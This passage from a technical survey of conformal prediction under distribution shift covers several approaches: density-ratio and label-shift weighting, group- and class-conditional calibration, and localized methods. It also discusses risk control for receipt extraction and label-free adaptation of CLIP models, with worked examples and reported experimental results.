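Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the density ratio directly. Their threshold is a function h(x), and the prediction set contains every y with s(x, y) ≤ h(x). They fit h by quantile regression, which charges 1 − α per unit when a calibration score lies above the threshold and α per unit when it lies below. Suppose h can be any function in some linear class. At the minimum, the calibration average of

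g(x) · (1[s(x, y) ≤ h(x)] − (1 − α))

is then zero for every function g in the class, where the bracket 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the density ratio w is in the class, this also holds for g = w. Weighting calibration averages by w turns them into deployment averages, so coverage in deployment is exactly 1 − α, even though nobody has identified w.

A class large enough to contain w may overfit the calibration data, so Joshi and colleagues add a penalty that pulls a multiple of h towards w. The squared distance between βh and w, averaged over calibration inputs, is

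β² · E_cal[h²] − 2β · E_dep[h] + a constant,

where the two averages are over calibration and deployment inputs. The operator can estimate both from unlabelled data. With unlimited data, coverage falls below the target by at most the root-mean-square distance between w and the nearest function in the class. With finite data there are further error terms.

They tested this on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells that had each received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. The images come from 51 laboratory experiments that differ in lighting and cell shape. A network had been trained on 37 of the experiments, and each of the other 14 served in turn as deployment data, with the remaining 13 used for calibration. On average, coverage differed from the 90 percent target by 5.36 percentage points with ordinary split conformal prediction and by 4.03 with weights estimated by logistic regression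 on the network's features. These weights removed only about a quarter of the deviation, even though the shift was between laboratory runs of the same kind of experiment. The new method reduced the difference to 1.56 points with prediction sets of similar size.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the classifier, using it to estimate the ratios from prompt embeddings, but changes the share at infinity by replacing the new prompt's own weight with the largest weight among the calibration prompts. This prevents one unusual prompt from making its own prediction set contain everything, and it gives the whole batch a single threshold.

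With this choice, the share at infinity lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1). At α = 0.10, the prediction sets always contain every answer if the effective sample size n_eff is below 9, and never need to if it is above 81. But the method loses the exact guarantee that true density ratios would provide. Its coverage bound has an error term that nobody can compute without deployment labels, similar to the one in Barber and colleagues' bound.

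Lin and colleagues tested 16 open language models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, several models had coverage below 90 percent in more than half of the pairs. The new method raised every model's median coverage and made the prediction sets modestly larger. Coverage improved most where it had been lowest, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the method does more than enlarge all sets. But uneven weights also increase the share of weight at infinity, which raises the threshold regardless of which questions receive the weight. Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary weighted conformal prediction and tested it only on text.

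*WQLCP* (Alijani and Najjaran, 2025) weights calibration images using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Each calibration image's weight is its reconstruction error divided by that of the test image. This divisor is the same for every calibration image, so it cancels from the published formula for the weighted quantile. Calibration images that are harder to reconstruct therefore get more weight, whether or not the deployment images resemble them.

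A separate step does respond to the deployment data. It multiplies all test scores by a high quantile of the test images' reconstruction errors, or by 1 if that quantile is below 1, which lets more classes into the prediction sets. The factor depends on image resolution and on the units of the pixel values. Neither step approximates a density ratio, so the guarantee of weighted conformal prediction does not apply.

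The table shows coverage in their experiments for a target of 0.90, with the average number of classes per set in brackets. They don't name a network for the ordinary weighted method.

| Test images | APS with ViT-B | Ordinary weighted method | WQLCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.892 (4.6) | 0.880 (10.5) | 0.950 (1.8) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.879 (9.1) | 0.870 (18.8) | 0.940 (6.7) |
| ImageNet-R | 0.797 (27.5) | 0.750 (8.5) | 0.850 (8.3) |
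| ImageNet-A | 0.702 (16.4) | 0.650 (7.3) | 0.740 (9.5) |

WQLCP achieves higher coverage than APS with smaller sets, but it still misses the coverage target on renditions and hard photographs. About 12 percent of the ImageNet-A images had very high reconstruction errors, and coverage on these was only 0.42. Alijani and Najjaran attribute part of the reduction in set size to updating the underlying network on new data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

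### Weights for label shift and changed relations

The argument for weighted exchangeability also works if the weight depends on the answer. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* gives the general form, in which w(x, y) is the ratio of the joint densities of input and answer, and cites Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) for the case of label shift. Under label shift, the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before, so the ratio reduces to

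w(y) = (share of y in deployment) / (share of y in calibration).

The true answer for a new input is unknown, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests whether each candidate answer belongs in the prediction set using that candidate's own weight.

Suppose 90 of 100 calibration invoices are in dollars and 10 in euros, and the share of euro invoices rises to 40 percent in deployment. Each dollar invoice gets a weight of 0.60/0.90 = 0.67 and each euro invoice a weight of 0.40/0.10 = 4, so the calibration weights still add up to 100. When the method tests "euro" for a new invoice, the share of the total weight at infinity is 4/104, or 3.8 percent. When it tests "dollar", the share is 0.67/100.67, or 0.7 percent. The larger share gives "euro" a more lenient threshold.

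The operator can estimate the new shares without labels, because the model's error rates for each currency stay the same under label shift. If the model answers "euro" on 90 percent of euro invoices and 5 percent of dollar invoices, and now does so on 39 percent of all invoices, the share e of euro invoices solves

0.90·e + 0.05·(1 − e) = 0.39,

which gives e = 0.40. This fails if the model cannot tell the currencies apart, or if the new euro invoices come from suppliers with unfamiliar layouts, since its error rates then change too. A currency that is absent from the calibration data has no finite weight.

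Under concept shift, the ratio depends on both the input and the answer, so it cannot be estimated from unlabelled data alone. Wang and Qiao (2025) therefore use a small number of labelled deployment examples in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*. They assume that the probability of each class given an input may change, but that the order of inputs ranked by that probability does not. For example, if a patient who smokes was more likely to have a disease than one who does not, this must still be true in the new population, even if both risks have changed.

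One method estimates a separate density ratio for each class and calibrates on old and deployment examples together. When the calibration data include several deployment examples, each example's weight becomes a sum over all the ways the examples could have come from the two distributions, and an algebraic identity makes these sums fast to compute. If the class-specific ratios are exact, coverage holds for any score. The assumption about order makes a score learned from the old data useful on the deployment data.

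In simulations with three classes, five input variables and a target coverage of 0.90, the method had an average coverage of 0.903 with estimated weights. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction, which ignores the change in class probabilities, reached 0.811, lower than the 0.885 from calibrating only on the few labelled deployment examples. On health records with artificially altered labels, coverage was 0.898 for the method, 0.834 for ordinary weighted conformal prediction and 0.854 for calibrating only on the labelled deployment examples.

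In *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024), Ai and Ren weight for covariate shift and add a robustness parameter that widens the sets to allow for a limited change in the relation between input and answer. The user has to choose that limit.

### New layouts and image styles

Weights can correct for a layout that was rare in calibration and has become common, but not for one that was absent. Suppose a classifier separates a new supplier's invoices perfectly from the old ones, and the operator restricts its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, as Tibshirani and colleagues did. Each calibration page then has a weight of 1/99 and each new page 99. With fewer than about 88,000 calibration pages, the new page's share of the total weight exceeds 10 percent and its prediction set contains every candidate. That set is valid, and the operator can at least see from it that the calibration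 data are no use for such pages.

Methods that drop or replace the new input's own weight do not give this warning. Lin and colleagues set the share at infinity from the largest calibration weight, so if all the weights are equally low, the result is ordinary split conformal prediction, although they write that their method becomes more conservative in that case. The new supplier's invoices would get the old threshold even though nothing in the calibration data resembles them. Slight differences among the low weights can make matters worse. A calibration page with a probability of 0.001 counts ten times as much as one with 0.0001, so the threshold may depend on a few old pages that look slightly more like the new ones.

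The same problem arises with image style. A collection of ordinary photographs contains few sketches or cartoons, so reweighting the photographs cannot show how the model scores a sketch. Even correct weights restore only marginal coverage, so for classes that the model rarely recognises in sketches, the prediction sets can still almost always omit the correct label.

When a redesigned form puts a different field with a new printed label in a familiar position, weights based on the full page could in principle correct for the change if some calibration pages already had that label. Weights based on layout alone, such as the grid of occupied cells that Jin and colleagues use to retrieve similar pages, would be the same for both designs and so could not correct for it. If the printed label stays the same and only its meaning changes, no weights computed from unlabelled pages can help.

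In document data, both weighting and the correlation between fields on the same page reduce the effective sample size. If all fields on a page share its weight, the two reductions multiply. For 100 receipts with 17 fields each, the weights for scans and photographs reduce the effective sample size from 1,700 fields to about 660, and a design effect of 2.12 reduces it further to about 310. The exact guarantee still requires treating each document as one data point.

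None of the experiments above tests weights on document extraction, but DocILE's layout clusters would make such a test possible. A researcher could put documents from every cluster in both the calibration and test sets but draw the rare clusters more often for testing. The researcher would then know the true ratios and could compare coverage under them with coverage under ratios estimated from page embeddings. A second test set, with only clusters missing from the calibration data, would show whether the method returns very large prediction sets on unfamiliar layouts or keeps the old threshold and loses coverage.

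## Calibrating separately for groups, fields and classes

When the mix of scans and photographs among a company's receipts changes, reweighting works only if the company knows or can estimate the new mix. Setting separate thresholds for scans and photographs removes this requirement. Each calibration example belongs to exactly one group. The method is usually called Mondrian conformal prediction, after Piet Mondrian's paintings of non-overlapping rectangles. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) traces it to a 2003 paper by Vovk and colleagues.

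If the proportions of the groups change but the data within each group do not, coverage stays at 1 − α or higher.

1. The calibration examples in group g are exchangeable with a new input from group g, so the rank argument gives coverage c_g ≥ 1 − α in that group.
2. If a share q_g of the deployment inputs comes from group g, total coverage is the sum of q_g · c_g over all groups.
3. The shares add up to one, so total coverage is a weighted average of numbers that are all at least 1 − α. It is therefore at least 1 − α too, whatever the shares are.

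With 80 scans and 20 photographs at α = 0.10, seven scans and one photograph score above their group's threshold. If no scores are tied, expected coverage is 73/81 (90.1 percent) for scans and 19/21 (90.5 percent) for photographs, so expected total coverage stays between these two values for any mix of the two groups. With a single threshold, coverage fell to about 78 percent when photographs became more common.

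The same argument applies to selective risk, which is an average of the groups' risks weighted by their shares of the accepted values. With Learn-then-Test, the risk limits must hold in all groups at once, so the operator has to divide δ among the groups.

Since the calibration proportions don't matter, the company can label 200 scans and 200 photographs even if photographs are rare. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead proves a guarantee for weighting by group, and this guarantee also holds for any number of calibration examples per group. Weighting lets a small group share a threshold with larger ones, but the weights fit only one mix of groups, whereas separate thresholds work for every mix.

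### New groups and changes within a group

A supplier that is absent from the calibration data has no threshold of its own. The system can send that supplier's invoices for review. If it instead assigns them to the most similar known template family, it changes what that family contains, and step 1 of the proof fails. An "other suppliers" group has the same problem because its members keep changing.

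Coverage for a group can also change when the mix of documents within it changes. Suppose 80 percent of a company's German invoices are scans with coverage of 0.95 and 20 percent are photographs with coverage of 0.70. Coverage for German invoices is then 0.90. If the share of photographs doubles, coverage drops to 0.85. Separate thresholds for German scans and German photographs would prevent this drop, but a single threshold for all German invoices does not. If a new phone app makes the photographs blurrier, however, no way of dividing the old calibration data helps, because none of the old photographs are like the new ones.

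### How small a group can be

When groups are calibrated separately, each needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples for a finite threshold, which is nine at α = 0.10, 19 at α = 0.05 and 49 at α = 0.02. With this minimum, the threshold is the group's highest calibration score. Coverage meets the target on average but varies widely between calibration sets. With nine examples at α = 0.10, about 13 percent of calibration sets give the group coverage below 0.80, if the examples are independent and their scores have no ties. With 100 examples, the standard deviation of coverage falls from nine percentage points to three.

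The number of labels needed grows quickly when groups combine several features. Three languages, four scanners and 20 template families make 240 groups. Even if the documents are spread evenly across the groups, the company needs at least 2,160 labeled documents at α = 0.10 and 11,760 at α = 0.02.

For fields that occur once per document, such as an invoice total, grouping by field type also prevents correlation between fields on the same page from breaking the guarantee, as it does when all fields share one threshold. Each invoice adds at most one example to the group of totals, and these examples are exchangeable if the invoices are. Line items do not get this benefit because they occur many times on a page. All the thresholds also come from the same invoices, so an unlucky calibration set may lower coverage for several fields at once.

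### Groups in the input and groups in the answer

When pages are grouped by template family, scanner or language, all candidate answers for a page use the same threshold, because an operator can see the page's group before the model makes a prediction. Calibrating separately for these groups protects against a covariate shift that changes only their proportions.

If the groups are defined by the true answer, each candidate answer has its own threshold. This class-conditional calibration protects against any label shift, without requiring an estimate of the new class shares. With 90 dollar and 10 euro invoices in the calibration set and α = 0.10, the euro threshold is the highest of the ten euro scores. Coverage for euro invoices is then at least 90 percent, whether they make up 10 or 40 percent of deployment.

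Setting a separate cut-off for each predicted currency does not protect a review rule against label shift, because the rule depends on the model's answer rather than the true one. Suppose a model answers "euro" on 90 percent of euro invoices and 5 percent of dollar invoices. If 40 percent of invoices are in euros, about 8 percent of its "euro" answers are wrong. If the share of euro invoices falls to 10 percent, a third of its "euro" answers are wrong, although the model treats each currency as before.

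When there are many classes, some may have too few examples to set their own thresholds. Clustered conformal prediction, which Sharma and Dutta attribute to Ding and colleagues (2023), pools similar classes. For example, 1,000 classes with four examples each would all have infinite thresholds at α = 0.10 if calibrated separately, while 20 clusters of 50 classes would have 200 examples each. Coverage then holds on average within each cluster, but it holds for a single class only if that class's scores follow the same distribution as those in the rest of the cluster.

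### Overlapping groups and families of reweightings

All these guarantees have the same form. If inputs like x become f(x) times as common in deployment and nothing else changes, coverage is at least 1 − α exactly when

E[f(X) · (1[answer covered] − (1 − α))] ≥ 0,

where the average is over the calibration distribution. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, show that requiring the average to be exactly zero for every possible f amounts to full conditional coverage, which is unattainable. They therefore let the user choose a family of functions f. Each type of calibration corresponds to a family:

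| Calibration | Reweightings f that keep coverage at 1 − α |
|---|---|
| One threshold | Constants, meaning no shift |
| One threshold per input group | Any function that is constant within each group |
| One threshold per class | Any function that is constant within each class |
| One threshold per cluster | Any function that is constant within each cluster |

When groups do not overlap, setting f to 1 inside one group and 0 elsewhere gives coverage in that group. Conversely, coverage in every group implies coverage under any change in the groups' proportions, because every non-negative function that is constant within each group is a sum of these 0–1 functions with non-negative weights. For classes and clusters of classes, f depends on the answer instead of the input.

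Groups may also overlap, since one invoice can be German, photographed and from a certain template family. Instead of computing 240 separate thresholds, the operator can make the threshold a sum, h(x), with one term for the language, one for the scanner and one for the template family. Gibbs and colleagues fit these terms by quantile regression, the technique that Joshi and colleagues use for unknown density ratios:

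1. For each candidate answer y, they add its score to the calibration scores as if y were the true answer.
2. They fit h to all n + 1 scores.
3. They include y in the prediction set if s(x, y) ≤ h(x).

As before, the regression makes the share of covered points, weighted by f, equal to 1 − α for every non-negative f in the family, apart from points exactly on the threshold. Here the fit treats the new input like the calibration examples, so exchangeability carries this balance over to the new input. Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α under every non-negative f in the family, including within each group. If the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage in group G exceeds 1 − α by at most

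K / ((n + 1) · P(G)),

where K is the number of groups. With 27 overlapping groups and 2,000 calibration examples, this is 5.4 percentage points for a group that contains a quarter of the inputs.

Leaving the new input out of the fit is faster but weakens the guarantee. In their simulations, ordinary quantile regression fell noticeably short of the target when the number of fitted terms was 5 or 10 percent of the number of calibration examples. Their method stayed close to the target.

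A sum of terms does not protect against every change in how features combine. In the earlier example of addresses and number formats, the share of invoices whose address and format match falls from 90 to 50 percent, so matching invoices become 0.56 times as common and the others five times as common. Adding a weight for the address to a weight for the format cannproduce these ratios. The weights of the two matching combinations would have to add up to the same total as those of the two non-matching ones, but the totals needed are 1.1 and 10. Adding a group for invoices whose address and format do not match solves this, but the operator has to think of it beforehand.

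Kandinsky conformal prediction, named after a painter of overlapping shapes, extends the method to groups that depend on both the input and the answer, such as photographed euro invoices. Membership can also be a probability. Suppose nobody recorded which scanner produced each page, but a classifier can estimate it. If only the scanners' shares change, pairs (x, y) become more common by the factor

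f(x, y) = Σ_z (new share of z / old share of z) · P(scanner z | x, y).

This is a sum of membership probabilities, each multiplied by a constant, so the method covers it. The method also needs only one regression for all new inputs.

Bairaktari and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, coverage under any shift in the family is close to 1 − α. Their bound on the difference is loose: for photographs that become 3.5 times as common, with 10,000 calibration examples, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, one term alone is 8.6 percentage points. They tested the method on income data from 31 American states and on online comments, but not on images or documents. On the comments, it came closest to the target coverage across groups when there were more than 500 calibration examples per group on average. With 250, class-conditional calibration did better.

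### Weighting by similarity to the new image

Localized conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration images that more closely resemble the new image, instead of using fixed groups. It then adjusts the error level so that marginal coverage still holds. Its guarantee is therefore no stronger than that of a single threshold, but it may improve coverage for particular kinds of image.

In *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026) ran tests with four versions of CLIP on nine image collections, using 1,000 calibration images for each collection. One collection has 397 scene classes, which leaves about 2.5 calibration images per class, far too few to set a separate threshold for each class.

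Using the cosine similarity of CLIP's image vectors as the weight did not reliably help. On a collection of textures, the average LAC set grew from 15.8 to 17.0 classes with one CLIP model. Fuchs and colleagues then passed the similarities through a steep S-shaped curve, which reduced the average to 14.6. The original similarities may vary too little, since an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets only 1.5 times the weight of one with 0.6. A curve with steepness 30 and midpoint 0.9 raises that ratio to about 4,000.

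They chose the curve's shape by minimising set size on the calibration images, which formally breaks the rule that everything except the threshold must be fixed before calibration. The effect on coverage is probably small, because they tried only 90 combinations of settings on 1,000 images.

The smaller sets did not make coverage much more even across classes. The average gap between a class's coverage and the 90 percent target was 0.13 on the textures with ordinary LAC and 0.12 with the transformed weights, and it hardly changed on most other collections. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that localization is not enough to even out coverage between classes. Their calibration and test images came from the same collections, so the experiment does not test the method under shift.

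### Grouping extracted values by evidence on the page

Gurram tested whether separate cut-offs let a review rule for document extraction accept more values. On his 800 receipts, he compared a single cut-off with separate cut-offs under three groupings. The first grouping splits the values into thirds by the strength of their evidence on the receipt. This strength is how well a value matches the recognised text, divided by the number of places that match equally well, so a "2" that occurs in four places scores a quarter as much as one that occurs once. The other two groupings use field types, based on either the most frequent field names or a fixed list of keywords.

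The table shows acceptance rates at a target risk of 10 percent, with a logistic regression on five signals as the confidence score.

| What the rule controls | Single cut-off | By evidence | By frequent field names | By keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.144 | 0.127 |
| Risk, with 90% probability | 0.091 | 0.171 | 0.043 | 0.097 |

In the first row, Gurram fitted the score and the cut-offs on the same receipts. Using separate receipts for each step gives almost the same increase, from 0.128 to 0.212. The 0.171 in the second row is the result when each group has its own 10 percent chance of failure. To protect against changed proportions, the risk limit must hold in all three groups at once, and the acceptance rate is then 0.160.

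Grouping values by the strength of their evidence helps when the score fails to separate correct values from wrong ones. Suppose 100 values with strong evidence include five errors, 100 with weak evidence include 25, and the score ranks both groups alike. Overall, 15 percent of the values are wrong, so a single cut-off with a 10 percent error limit accepts nothing. Separate cut-offs accept the 100 values with strong evidence, because only 5 percent of them are wrong.

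If the weak-evidence group had only 15 errors, however, a single cut-off could accept all 200 values at exactly 10 percent risk, while separate cut-offs would still accept only 100. This contradicts a proposition in Gurram's paper that grouping never lowers the acceptance rate when the score carries no information within the groups. But the single cut-off accepts more values only because the other group's lower error rate offsets the weak-evidence group's higher one. If values with weak evidence become more common in deployment, the single cut-off's risk rises above 10 percent.

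Grouping did not help when the score was learned. Gurram's model of small decision trees already uses evidence and field type as inputs. The three groupings accepted between 27.2 and 30.7 percent of the values, compared with 31.8 percent for a single cut-off, and their average risks of 0.101 to 0.105 were slightly above the limit. In an earlier run, he removed field type from the model and grouped by it instead, which reduced the acceptance rate from 32.6 to 25.0 percent.

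Grouping also did worse on FUNSD, a set of English forms. There, 67.6 percent of the extracted values were correct, compared with 49.0 percent on the receipts. Under a rule that controls risk with 90 percent probability, a single cut-off accepted 28.0 percent of the values, while grouping by evidence accepted 14.9 percent. The single cut-off could already meet the target, so grouping mainly left fewer values for each test. For example, a cut-off that accepts 66 calibration values can pass a single test at 10 percent risk and δ = 0.10 with three errors. If those values are divided into three groups of 22, each group passes only with no errors.

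Grouping by evidence did not have the same advantage with other extractors on the receipts. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-14B, the rules that hold with 90 percent probability accepted at most 0.5 percent of the values under any grouping. When Gurram controlled only the average risk, grouping by field type did best, and the difference between grouping by evidence and a single cut-off could be due to chance. He attributes this to the models' weaker confidence signals. The AUC of their stated confidence was 0.61 and 0.68, compared with 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grouping does not rank the values within a group, so finding a subset with few enough errors still depends on the score.

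The result for Sonnet 5 is also less independent than it looks, because Gurram first chose to group by evidence using 400 of the same receipts. When a software fault disabled one of the signals in the score, grouping by field type did better even for Sonnet 5. An operator who changes extractors therefore cannot assume that the old grouping is still best, and should compare groupings on data not used to set the cut-offs. All of Gurram's calibration and test receipts came from the same collection, so he did not test whether any grouping protects against a shift.

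### Class-conditional thresholds on sketches

Moving from photographs to sketches changes the images within every class. Sharma and Dutta tested whether class-conditional thresholds could still help the ImageNet classes with almost no coverage on sketches.

On ordinary photographs, they did raise the lowest coverage of any class, from about 0.20 to between 0.52 and 0.55 with APS. This is still far below the target of 0.90, but chance alone can explain the gap, because each class had only about 25 photographs for calibration and 25 for testing. Even under full exchangeability, the lowest measured coverage among 1,000 such classes would average about 0.56.

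The same thresholds did not help on sketches. The table shows APS coverage for CLIP:

| Calibration | Marginal coverage | Worst class | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, one threshold | 0.862 | 0.00 | 26.7 |
| Photographs, one threshold per class | 0.873 | 0.00 | 45.3 |
| Photographs, one threshold per cluster | 0.830 | 0.00 | 29.6 |
| Labelled sketches, one threshold per class | 0.911 | 0.75 | 39.2 |

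Class-conditional thresholds from photographs produced larger prediction sets than those from sketches, but the extra candidates went to the wrong classes. The rank correlation between the photograph and sketch thresholds was only 0.09 to 0.20, depending on the model, and about 55 percent of classes needed a higher threshold on sketches. Some of this mismatch is noise, because each threshold depends on a few dozen images at most. But clustering, which reduces the noise by pooling classes, did not reduce the share of classes with very low coverage. Sharma and Dutta conclude that limited data per class cannot be the whole explanation.

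They also tried to set class-conditional thresholds without labels by treating the model's first choice for each sketch as the true class. Marginal coverage fell to between 0.61 and 0.71, and 36 to 57 percent of classes had coverage below the simulated floor of 0.70, compared with 10 to 12 percent for a single threshold. The model's first choice always has a low APS score, so using it as the label makes the thresholds too low. These labels are also wrong most often in the classes that most need a higher threshold.

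Labelled sketches help, but many are needed. With five or fewer per class, every threshold is infinite, so every prediction set contains all 1,000 classes. Coverage for the worst class was 0.41 to 0.46 with 10 sketches per class and 0.50 to 0.55 with 15. The prediction sets in these two cases averaged between 33 and 74 classes.

These low figures are compatible with a successful repair. With 10 labelled sketches per class, expected coverage in each class is 10/11, or 91 percent, but some of the 1,000 classes will by chance have calibration samples that give much lower coverage. If the other 40 sketches per class are used for testing, the lowest coverage measured in any class would typically be about 0.43, even with perfect exchangeability. With 15 labels and 35 test sketches per class, it would be about 0.54. Labelled sketches restore the guarantee for each class on average over calibration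 samples, but making coverage reliable in the worst of 1,000 classes takes far more than the 15,000 labels in this test.

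## Adapting the model or threshold without new labels

An operator who cannot label new images still has the old labelled ones and can usually collect plenty of unlabelled new ones. If the operator uses the old labels both to tune the model to the task and to calibrate it, the scores of the calibration images are no longer exchangeable with those of new images. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues show that tuning CLIP's predictions on the calibration labels makes coverage miss its target, even if all the images come from one collection. Gurram's flexible confidence score for receipts failed for the same reason.

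A simple adapter shows how this happens. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, build a new prototype for class c from its text vector t_c and the vectors vᵢ of its labelled images:

w_c = t_c + Σᵢ vᵢ, where the sum runs over the labelled images of class c.

Each calibration image is therefore part of its own class's prototype. Suppose each class has 16 labelled images, and different images of the same class have an average cosine similarity of 0.7. A calibration image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its similarities to the images in its class's prototype add up to 1 + 15 × 0.7 = 11.5. For a new image of the same class, they add up to 16 × 0.7 = 11.2. The calibration image has this advantage only for its true class, so its true label gets a lower nonconformity score than a new image's true label would, and the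 threshold ends up too low.

*LATA* (Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of the effect on nine medical tasks, using vision-language models for tissue samples, eye photographs and chest X-rays. Adapting the models with 16 labelled images per class raised average accuracy from 50.2 to 67.1 percent. When the same images were also used to set the LAC threshold, coverage was 84.2 percent for a target of 90 and 92.1 percent for a target of 95. In both cases, the prediction sets missed the true label about 1.6 times as often as permitted.

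Adapting on half of the labelled images and calibrating on the other half would restore the guarantee, but each step would have only eight images per class. Labelling a second set is another option, though Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues consider this unrealistic for rare diseases.

### Aligning calibration and test images

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues propose Conf-OT, which adapts the predictions without fitting them to individual labels. It uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two distributions, to spread the images over the classes so that the total similarity between images and classes is as high as possible while each class receives a fixed share of the images.

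1. Compute CLIP's similarity between every class and every image, with the calibration and test images in one table.
2. Turn the similarities into positive weights by exponentiating them.
3. Rescale the weights of each class so that its share of the total equals its share of the calibration labels.
4. Rescale the weights of each image so that all images have the same total.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 three times. The weights of each image, scaled to add up to one, are its new class probabilities.
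6. Separate the calibration images from the test images again and run split conformal prediction with the new probabilities.

Suppose CLIP sees four photographs and thinks each is more likely to be a lynx than a fox, but half of the calibration labels are "fox". Starting from CLIP's probabilities, one round of rescaling has this effect:

| Photograph | "Lynx" before | "Lynx" after |
|---|---|---|
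| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The order of the photographs stays the same, but the two least lynx-like ones now count as foxes.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested Conf-OT on 15 image collections, including ImageNet and its sketch and rendition variants. The table shows the average number of classes per prediction set for one CLIP model at a target coverage of 90 percent. Actual coverage was 89.9 or 90.0 percent in every case.

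| Score | CLIP alone | Conf-OT | Conf-OT with equal class shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 5.52 | 4.40 | 5.32 |
| APS | 9.87 | 7.64 | 8.72 |
| RAPS | 8.12 | 6.68 | 7.57 |

Accuracy rose from 63.8 to 66.7 percent. The method needs no training, and for the 50,000 ImageNet photographs it added 1.1 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Much of the improvement comes from the class shares in step 3, which slightly weaken the guarantee. The shares depend on the calibration images' labels but not on the new image's unknown label, so the procedure does not treat all examples identically. Assuming equal shares for all classes avoids this, but the sets then shrink much less. The effect on coverage is probably negligible with many calibration labels, and it is not visible in the measured coverage.

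These experiments used half of each collection for calibration and the other half for testing, so the threshold for sketches, for example, was set using other sketches. The results therefore show that Conf-OT makes prediction sets smaller when the data are exchangeable, but they do not show that it restores coverage after a shift.

### Refitting the model for every candidate answer

Conf-OT ignores which label belongs to which calibration image. Full conformal adaptation, from Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, uses this information without giving the calibration images an advantage over the new one. For each new image and each candidate class y, it takes these steps:

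1. Add the new image to the calibration images, as if y were its true label.
2. Fit the adapter to all n + 1 labelled images.
3. Use the fitted adapter to compute the scores of all n + 1 images with their labels.
4. Include y in the prediction set if the new image's score is at or below the threshold from the n calibration scores.

When y is the true label, the adapter has fitted the new image in the same way as the others. With the adapter described above, the new image is now part of its class's prototype and also benefits from its similarity to itself. The fit does not depend on the order of the images, so exchangeable images have exchangeable scores and the usual rank argument applies. A wrong y may produce a strange fit, but this does not affect coverage, which depends only on whether the set includes the true label.

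This method requires a separate fit for each candidate class of each image. For a collection of 30,000 skin-tissue images with 16 classes, fitting by gradient descent would take at least 2.8 seconds per image, or about 23 hours in total. To avoid this, Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues designed an adapter that only adds up vectors. It takes 30 milliseconds per image, or 15 minutes in total. They warn that the method may still be too slow for tasks with many classes.

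### Smoothing predictions over similar images

LATA rests on the idea that images that look alike usually belong to the same class. It links each image to its 15 nearest neighbours among the calibration and test images together, and gives closer neighbours a larger weight Wᵢⱼ. If qᵢ(k) is the model's original probability of class k for image i, LATA repeatedly computes

zᵢ(k) ∝ qᵢ(k) · exp(γ · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · zⱼ(k)),

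where the sum runs over the neighbours, z starts out equal to q, and γ controls the strength of the smoothing. After each of eight rounds, it rescales the probabilities of each image to add up to one.

For example, suppose the model gives an image a probability of 0.40 for "lynx" and 0.60 for "tabby cat", while all 15 neighbours have 0.90 for "lynx" and 0.10 for "tabby cat". With γ = 0.35 and a weight of 0.37 for each neighbour, one round multiplies the odds of "lynx" by about 4.7, which raises its probability to 0.76.

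Bozorgtabar and colleagues also change the nonconformity score. They train a separate network on other labelled data beforehand to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong about an image and which labels are plausible for it. The new score is higher for images that are probably difficult and lower for plausible labels. Smoothing alone reduced the average LAC set from 3.99 classes to 3.14, and the modified score reduced it only slightly further, to 3.07.

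The table compares the methods on the nine medical tasks at a target of 90 percent, with the average number of classes per set in brackets.

| Method | Accuracy | LAC coverage | APS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.2% | 0.890 (3.99) | 0.900 (4.05) |
| Same labels for adaptation and calibration | 67.1% | 0.842 (2.40) | 0.858 (2.56) |
| Full conformal adaptation | 67.1% | 0.896 (2.91) | 0.898 (3.06) |
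| Conf-OT | 53.1% | 0.899 (3.18) | 0.899 (3.13) |
| LATA | 57.0% | 0.900 (3.07) | 0.900 (2.95) |

Full conformal adaptation keeps the higher accuracy and loses almost no coverage. Its sets are somewhat larger than those from the invalid procedure, which were small partly because their threshold was too low. LATA's sets are about as large as those from full conformal adaptation, but its accuracy is ten percentage points lower.

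In their experiments on these tasks, Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues found that coverage often missed the target on individual collections, even without adaptation. They point out that the test images come from patients who are not in the calibration data. The calibration sets also contain equal numbers of each class, whereas the test sets may not. Choosing a different method does not remove these small differences.

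### Why equal treatment cannot create exchangeability

Full conformal adaptation, LATA, and Conf-OT with equal class shares are all symmetric, meaning that swapping two images in the pool swaps their adapted predictions and changes nothing else. So if the images and their true labels were exchangeable before the adaptation, the scores are exchangeable afterwards.

A method that uses no labels can still lose coverage. TransCLIP, another method that adapts CLIP's predictions to unlabelled test images, had a LAC coverage of only 0.726 on the medical tasks. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found a smaller loss of coverage on their 15 collections, and suspect that TransCLIP does not optimise the calibration and test images jointly.

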